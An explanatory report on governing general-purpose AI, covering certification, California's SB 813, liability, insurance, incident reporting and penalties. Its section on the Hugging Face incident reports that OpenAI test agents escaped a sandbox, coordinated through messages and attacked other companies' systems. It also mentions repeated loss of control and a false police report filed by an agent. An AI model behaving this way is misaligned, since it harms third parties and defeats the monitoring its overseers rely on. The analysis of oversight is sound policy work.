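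*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that a company earn one certificate for its management and another for its product. This is attractive because good procedures make later models more likely to be sound too, while a product test can catch faults that the procedures did not prevent.

General-purpose models are difficult to certify as products. A crash test has an agreed speed and injury limit, but there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a virus. Developers also update their models often, so a certifier would have to either decide whether each update was small enough for the old certificate to remain valid or retest the model every few weeks.

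### What twenty jurisdictions require

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines who checks general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer. It covers 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom, plus the European Union.

The study covers laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026, found using the same search terms in every jurisdiction. It includes documents that define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or that address risks specific to such models. It excludes companies' voluntary commitments, court rulings and anything on defence. It divides the resulting 101 documents into provisions, normally one for each section. A section counts as a provision on evaluation or verification only if it directs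 an identifiable party to measure or check something and specifies what. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The search produced 136 such provisions in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety of them (66%) provide for self-assessment, and 30 (22%) allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and are counted in both groups, so at least 60 provide for self-assessment without an independent third party. Some of the provisions in neither group assign the assessment to a public authority.

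These figures describe documents and don't measure what companies do. A country that spreads its guidance over many short sections gets a higher count than one that writes a single strict rule, and the sample was not meant to be globally representative. More importantly, only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those six require the company that built the model to conduct evaluations. Most provisions that name a test also don't define what counts as failing it, so an independent certifier would often have no definite standard to apply.

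One of the two binding provisions is in the EU's AI Act, and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act (also called the Framework Act). The Korean act places its risk-management duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that use their models. Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean act's provisions on risk assessment mention public health and critical infrastructure but do not specifically mention biological weapons or loss of control. A certifier working only from those provisions could easily focus on more ordinary failures.

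The most explicit scheme for outside certification is in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws. Under a framework adopted in 2026 for the zone's Regulation 10, the data protection commissioner accredits certification bodies, which assess AI systems. The commissioner could already accredit certifiers for data protection, so the zone did not need a new regulator. The scheme is mandatory in form but applies only within the zone. It adds no new safety requirements, because it tests whether people keep control of a system, a condition that comes from 2023 data protection rules.

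As in Dubai, independent checking in the sample, where it exists, usually comes from financial supervision or data protection. This gets a scheme running quickly, but a certifier experienced in data protection may know little about testing a model for cyberattacks.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU had no harmonised standard for general-purpose models when Schwab and colleagues completed their mapping. Following such a standard would give developers a presumption of compliance, which the Code of Practice does not, so they can't yet get that presumption. The Commission could once give such a code general validity across the EU, but the 2026 amendments to the Act removed that power on the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect".

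A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without complying with the AI Act. A harmonised standard might give inspectors firmer criteria, but it would not necessarily lead to outside certification, because the Act does not require a third party to evaluate a general-purpose model.

### Government-licensed private certifiers

Governments could also license certifiers and reward the developers that pass their audits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes such a scheme for the United States. A public commission would license several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose a body or stay out, and those that joined would face an annual audit. The commission would periodically review the private bodies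 and could revoke their licences.

In return, a certified developer would get protection from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue for compensation. If a fraudster used a certified model to cheat pensioners, the pensioners could sue the fraudster but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the attack by its agents.

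Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing private bodies could try different methods, including using AI to monitor compliance. He proposes certifying each company as a whole because models change almost weekly. He also suggests weaker versions of the legal protection, such as one that applies only to incidents causing less than $500 million in damage.

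California considered a similar idea in SB 813. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier itself. Legislators steadily reduced the legal protection:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
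| January 2026 | No special protection |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The first version went much further than Ball's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. Under that version, if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was unnecessary, because a company that follows a good standard can already cite this in court.

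The final text of the law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire one, and the state does not endorse the models they examine. A companion bill, AB 1405, provides for a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

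California developed a supply of AI auditors before it created demand for them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) reports that SB 53 and SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, both lost their audit requirements before becoming law. Industry groups objected that AI auditing had no common standards and hardly any qualified auditors. This was a fair description, but few people have a reason to become auditors when no one is required to hire them.

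Virginia also adopted a framework for independent verification organisations, which took effect in July 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). Connecticut created a pilot programme, which *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) presents as a sign that policymakers want certification to work alongside regulation. The bill that Illinois legislators passed in May goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require an audit by a federally licensed organisation twice a year.

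### Whether certifiers would compete by being lenient

If developers can choose their certifier, a certifier that fails too many of them will lose business. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that this could cause a "race to the bottom", especially since the original bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was to revoke its designation.

Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all the developers that certifier approved should lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax. But this works only if developers believe the commission would revoke a licence. If five of the six leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might look for a reason not to do it. Revocation might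 also come too late for people already hurt, because the first version of SB 813 based legal protection on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury.

Governments can also limit how far standards fall by setting a minimum that every certifier must enforce. The first version of SB 813 did nearly the opposite by barring the attorney general from modifying a certifier's plan. The final law lets a certifier charge the company it examines market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying more for a pass, but a certifier can still become popular with companies because it rarely fails them.

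Removing the legal shield probably did more to reduce the danger, because a lenient certificate is much more valuable if it blocks lawsuits than if a judge or jury can examine how thorough the audit was. But careful developers also have less reason to volunteer without the shield, though they may still do so to attract corporate customers or to have better evidence if someone sues them.

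## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

The legal shield in the first versions of SB 813 would have been valuable to developers because people can already sue them under laws that don't mention AI. Governments can also use these laws to enforce safety promises that aren't legally binding on their own.

Consumer protection law prohibits companies from deceiving the public. A developer may have no duty to promise that it monitors its models, but if it makes that promise and it is untrue, the state can treat it as deception. The statement has to be specific enough to be proven false. A court could check "we monitor every test continuously" against the developer's logs, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test.

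Public nuisance law covers interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or the use of a road. A factory that leaks fumes over a town can be a nuisance even if its owner never promised anything. A court can order the owner to remove the danger, a remedy called abatement. Attempts to extend this law to modern products have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of prescription opioids.

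### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the tasks may have had no known solution. Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another, got onto the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. An internal research model did most of this. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and the attack did not improve their scores.

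Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They also got into accounts on four other services.

The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. It had to rebuild the affected systems and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data from Hugging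 Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI has admitted several failings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. OpenAI did not monitor models' reasoning in these tests, although it did in much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

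OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". It now requires monitoring for tests of this kind. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

### California's investigation and suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court.

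California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law through unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If the court agrees, a policy that OpenAI wrote voluntarily will have helped to prove that it broke the law.

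The other claim is public nuisance. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them. OpenAI could reply that the attack mainly harmed one company and that it has since fixed the weaknesses, so there is no longer a nuisance for a court to stop. The state's best answer is the number of other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases.

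The figure of 80 does not measure how serious the incidents were. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page might count the same as one that broke into Hugging Face. Bonta says he can't find out how serious each incident was because OpenAI has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The court has yet to decide whether Bonta's allegations are true. On some points, OpenAI's own account supports them at least in part:

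| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks | Staff saw some signs in late May, and some should have prompted an earlier response |
| Discovery | OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it | Its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |
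| Oversight | OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised tests | Its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| Openness | OpenAI withheld details of other incidents | It has published technical and independent reports and will keep working with the attorney general |

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The orders could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require monitoring in every test of a model with advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it switched the monitoring off. Such an order would be much more precise than anything in SB 53, although a judge has less technical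 help than a specialised regulator would.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, which might help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. That argument would not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions.

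Four non-profit organisations are seeking court orders in a broader case under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites incidents such as a false report that an Anthropic agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The organisations' position is weaker than Bonta's in one respect, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that the conduct cost them money or property.

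### Why California used older laws

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision as its legal basis, but not SB 53, whose reporting threshold the attack had not met. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets it rely on a breach of another statute. But Bonta would then have to show that the incident fits SB 53's narrow definitions, whereas he can prove deception or nuisance without showing that anyone was close to dying.

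Criminal hacking law would probably be harder to use. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires someone to hack a website knowingly. OpenAI's staff may have managed their agents poorly, but they did not know what the agents were doing, so they did not meet this requirement.

States have used consumer protection law against OpenAI before. In June, Florida sued OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT, alleging among other things that the company had falsely assured users the product was safe (Fortune, 2026). Boone counts at least eight states that have sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults.

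General laws cover harms that legislators didn't foresee, but a developer may learn what the law required only after a court has ruled against it. These cases could also encourage companies to say less, since a developer that promised nothing about its tests would be much safer from a deception claim. Frank incident reports are risky for a similar reason, as OpenAI's own report contains some of the best evidence for the state. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid the risk by keeping quiet. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which would cover incidents like this one.

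### Negligence and strict liability

Bonta is suing on behalf of the public. People and companies seeking compensation for their own losses more often sue for **negligence**, which requires proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In one current case, a plaintiff using the name Doe alleges that ChatGPT worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Doe's claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

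Courts and economists often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. For example, an agent being tested might have a 2% chance of escaping and doing $40 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and $200,000 of monitoring might cut that chance to 1%. The monitoring would reduce the expected damage by $400,000, which is more than it costs, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent and would have to pay if the agent escaped. If the developer paid for the monitoring and the agent escaped anyway, the hospital would probably get no compensation.

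Under **strict liability**, the developer would have to pay the hospital $40 million in either case. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, however good the cage was. American courts also apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

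Supporters of strict liability can point out that the hospital doesn't know what a careful developer would have done, and that the developer holds most of the records that could show it. Under strict liability, the hospital needs to prove only that the developer's agent caused the damage. The choice of liability rule also affects whether a developer runs a dangerous test. Even with monitoring, the test in the example has an expected cost to others of $400,000. A developer that expects to gain $300,000 from it would go ahead under a negligence rule, because it has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would cancel the test or look for a safer way to run it.

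Kahn first objects that strict liability might not work. One reason it might not is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident could do $500 billion of damage but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the developer has little financial reason to worry about the other $480 billion. Victims still have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if a criminal used several. Developers might also drop useful work because they would pay for the accidents while other people received much of the benefit.

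Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use it, fix the copies they have downloaded or switch them off. It may also earn nothing from most users. If it had to pay for every harm they caused, it might stop publishing weights. Supporters of strict liability could answer that this is the right result for a model that makes mass harm easy, but that argument is less convincing for a small translation model. A sensible rule would therefore probably apply only to models with the most dangerous capabilities.

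The third drawback in Kahn's article is that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay whenever a law firm misuses its model, it may prefer to offer legal services itself, so that it controls the risk and keeps the profit. Legislators could reduce this pressure by making the law firm share responsibility for harm it was better placed to prevent.

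The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill would also have classed AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

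### How insurers could enforce safety

A developer facing large lawsuits has a reason to buy insurance. The insurer then has a reason to care about safety, and it can charge careless companies more. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $100 million, an insurer must charge at least $1 million a year to break even. If better monitoring halves that chance, the insurer can lower the premium by about $500,000 a year, so any monitoring system that costs less than that saves the developer money.

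An insurer can also set conditions. It could refuse to pay for an accident during a test if the developer ran the test without monitoring, as OpenAI did in July. It could also require an outside audit before selling or renewing a policy. Insurers have long done this kind of work. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured, because explosions were common and preventing them saved it money. AI insurers would need auditors with similar practical knowledge of AI systems.

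Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers limit this by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. California law also bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in unfair competition cases brought by the attorney general, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself if it lost such a case to Bonta.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A company that uses a chatbot may therefore lose cover without noticing. Meanwhile, some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI models that perform worse than their makers promised. This suits a supplier whose fraud detector misses too many frauds, but it is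 very different from insurance against an AI agent attacking hospitals.

Insurers struggle to cover rare, very large losses because their business depends on pooling many risks that are unlikely to go wrong together. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and will usually get between 80 and 120, so it can safely set aside a little over $120 million. But if all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, one flaw could hit them all at once. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer would owe $10 billion in the year it happened.

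The insurer also has to guess how likely such a disaster is, because no one has enough experience of frontier AI accidents to say whether the yearly chance is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. For a loss of $100 billion, the first implies a yearly premium of at least $100 million and the second at least $10 million.

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a nuclear plant's operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. All the operators share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Leading AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a financial reason to complain about a reckless member. But a limit on liability would give developers less to lose from the worst accidents.

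The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that developers pay in advance for risks too large for them to cover afterwards. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the developer would owe more than the cost of the modest damage its agents did. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a far worse outcome with no better data than an insurer has.

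## How violations are discovered and whether penalties deter them

A developer pays a fine only if someone finds out what it did, and most breaches of AI rules leave no trace outside the company. If staff skip a test or switch off a monitor, customers see the same product as before. Authorities therefore rely mainly on reports from the developer and its employees. Sometimes a victim comes forward. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

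### Incident reports

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring them in January 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk have 2 to 15 days to report an incident to the AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities. In California, frontier developers normally have 15 days to report one to the Office of Emergency Services.

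The EU code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires the developer's first report to give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the developer has done in response. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days after that, it must submit a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses.

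The deadline for the first report runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack, so under the code's five-day limit a report on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, would have been on time. A developer that never noticed would have had no deadline. To limit this problem, the code instructs signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

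Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, Gao (2026) reported in *EU AI Regulation Enters "Substantive Enforcement" Stage*. But OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Benifei's complaint therefore seems more accurate about what Parliament and the public knew. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require reports of future ones.

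Developers have a reason to report as little as possible, because a report may start an investigation. Under the European Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but officials can still use it to decide what to ask next. California's law exempts reports from public records requests, so the public can't see them (*SB 53*). The office that receives them also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

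### Whistleblowers in California and the EU

Employees may know about a breach that their company has not reported. Together, SB 53 and California's older labour law protect any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, such as an unreported incident, a misleading statement about risk, or a company's failure to follow its own framework.

The protection is much narrower when the company has broken no law. SB 53 then protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an engineer who builds billing software notices that an internal model gives excellent advice on making a virus, and the company has complied with SB 53, the engineer could lose their job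 for telling the attorney general, although a colleague on the biosecurity team could make the same report with legal protection.

California's SB 53 does not protect contractors and outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to look for these dangers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell describes how amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most employees from the definition of a whistleblower. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let some use the law unfairly against companies, which also worried about their trade secrets.

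Employees need only reasonable cause to report a danger under SB 53, and any employee can report a legal violation before it does harm. Winshell therefore goes too far in suggesting that employees must wait until someone is hurt or correctly predict a catastrophe. New York's existing law is still considerably broader, because it covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

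Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower and up to $1 million for other violations. The employee can also sue, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. LawAI expects lawsuits to deter companies more than the fine does, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds the remedies ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from taking back shares. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate hearing that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

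Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and update the employee who made a report every month and the board every quarter. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information about training compute and revenue.

The EU's arrangements cover more people. Since November 2025, employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI developers have been able to report suspected breaches to the AI Office, anonymously if they wish (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An encrypted inbox lets officials ask further questions without learning who sent the report. Whistleblowers had no legal protection from being punished by their employer for breaking a confidentiality agreement until 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower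 Tool for AI Act*. This protection probably does little for an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

Members of the public can complain through a separate channel, but they have to give their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

### The resignations of 2026

Some employees speak publicly instead. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows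 down when needed.

These statements are good evidence that people with inside knowledge were worried enough to quit. They don't establish that either company broke a rule, because no law forbids a broken culture and an inspector can't check so vague a claim against records. A more specific statement would be far more useful. If the person who led OpenAI's safety reports told investigators that a particular report omitted a particular test result, the investigators could demand the drafts and check.

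Two resignations also can't show how common a view is, since contented employees rarely make announcements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, evidently shares Coxon's fear but has chosen to stay. He has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models to be low-risk.

Speaking publicly also has a legal drawback. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers or certain colleagues, but not those who go to the press.

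### When a fine deters a breach

Suppose a company cares only about profit. A fine will deter it from breaking a rule if

p × F + R > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose a fine, F is the size of the fine, R is the loss the company expects from damage to its reputation, and G is the company's gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could gain €300 million by releasing a model without the required safeguards. The maximum fine under the AI Act, 3% of turnover, is €900 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the company expects to pay only €90 million, so it breaks the rule. If reputation doesn't matter to the company, the fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above one in three (300 ÷ 900).

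The table compares this with other penalties. The gain is 300 million in every row, in euros or dollars.

| Cost if the authorities act | Expected cost at 10% detection | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| €900 million fine | €90 million | Above 33% |
| €900 million fine and €600 million in lost business | €150 million | Above 20% |
| $1 million, the cap for one violation of SB 53 | $100,000 | Impossible |
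| $365 million, if each day of a year counted as a violation | $36.5 million | Above 82% |

A single $1 million penalty can't deter this breach even if the state catches the company every time. The European maximum could deter it, but the Commission must keep fines proportionate and might well impose less for a first offence. If the fine were €300 million, the Commission would have to catch every breach to cancel out the gain. Nobody can estimate the chance of a fine yet, because the Commission has not fined any developer under these rules.

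Small penalties work better for duties that everyone can observe. If a large developer failed to publish a safety framework, the absence would be obvious, so the chance of detection would be close to 100%. If not publishing saved the developer $200,000, a $1 million penalty would be enough to deter it. The same penalty is much weaker against a company that publishes a framework and secretly ignores it.

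### How courts count violations

The size of a penalty can depend more on how a court counts violations than on the amount for each one. In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, or $5,000 per violation in total. If the court counted each of the 80 times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took during the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be $88 million. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its precautions and counted each person as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion.

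The highest of these totals is 12,500 times the lowest. Because the state's main complaint is deception, it may be more natural to count false statements, or the people who relied on them, than the agents' actions. A company can't know in advance which unit a court will choose. A cautious company may plan for the highest total, but one already inclined to take risks can easily persuade itself that the penalty will be small.

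### Orders and market restrictions

An order to stop selling a model can cost more than a fine. Suppose the invented company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or €500 million a month. If the Commission ordered it to stop selling its models there for two months, the company would lose €1 billion in revenue, which is more than the maximum fine, though it would save some running costs. The order would also take away part of what the company hoped to gain from the breach, which was to sell the model sooner.

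A fine is a known cost that a rich company can absorb, but an order stays in force until the company complies or the authority or a court lifts it. After the US export restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic trained a new safeguard within 18 days.

A market restriction also hurts hospitals, banks and other customers that rely on the model, so officials may hesitate to impose one. A developer that expects them to hesitate has less to fear. A narrower order, such as a ban on further tests without monitoring, does less damage to customers, so it is a more believable threat.

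### The proxy compliance model

A developer can also satisfy a formal requirement without reducing harm by much. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model from July 2026 to work out when this is profitable. It has a developer, a customer such as a hospital, and a regulator that needs evidence before it can impose a penalty. Events happen in this order:

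1. The developer decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm.
2. The customer buys the system if it meets a minimum standard of openness, such as having the right documents, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. The system either causes harm or doesn't. The regulator's chance of getting evidence depends on how open the system is and how closely the customer monitored it.

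Monitoring is useful to a customer because evidence of a violation helps it recover its losses, for instance by threatening to change supplier. That threat is not credible if the customer is a hospital that has built its records and staff training around one system. Evidence is then less useful to the hospital, so it monitors less.

The developer's best choice is to meet the minimum standard of openness exactly. That is enough to secure the sale, and more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. The developer reduces harm only until the next improvement would cost more than the penalties it avoids. Because the regulator often lacks evidence, the developer stops well before the point that would be best for society. This is proxy compliance, in which the developer's documents stay in order even though it does too little to reduce harm.

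In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of evidence is 1 − e^−(t + m), where t is openness and m is monitoring. With openness at the minimum of 0.2 and no monitoring, the chance is 18%. The system would cause harm 60% of the time if the developer did nothing.

| Setting | Monitoring (m) | Chance of evidence from openness and monitoring | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing supplier is expensive, no independent audits | 0.03 | 21% | 37% |
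| Changing supplier is cheaper, no independent audits | 0.10 | 26% | 27% |
| Changing supplier is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0 | 18% | 0% |

In the model, making it cheaper for customers to switch suppliers reduces harm by about a quarter. Strong audits eliminate the harm, which leaves customers nothing to monitor. With these numbers, audits less than half as strong would be enough, however expensive it was to switch. Audits are so effective here because they produce evidence that neither the developer nor a weak customer can withhold.

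Mandatory incident reports would also weaken proxy compliance if they reached the regulator in a usable form. Liability based on the harm itself, rather than on what the regulator could find out, would have the same effect. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The proposal would have made it easier to prove that a company was at fault, which is a weaker measure than the liability in the model. Benifei has since argued for new European liability rules, as Jahangir (2026) discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

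Burnat and Davidson chose the figures to illustrate the argument, so the figures don't estimate the effect of any real policy. The model assumes that the customer can see how much the developer has done to reduce harm, which few hospitals could. It leaves out reputation and assumes that audits are independent and thorough, but Burnat and Davidson warn that real audits can become a formality. They cite companies' patchy scores on the White House commitments as consistent with the model, though those scores mostly measured disclosure.

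### The race between developers

The proxy compliance model includes only one developer. When several compete, each may cut back on safety because it expects the others to do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each has a reason not to be.

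The table shows such a race with invented profits in millions of euros. Being careful takes time, and the first company to release a model wins most of the customers.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 500, B earns 500 | A earns 100, B earns 800 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 800, B earns 100 | A earns 200, B earns 200 |

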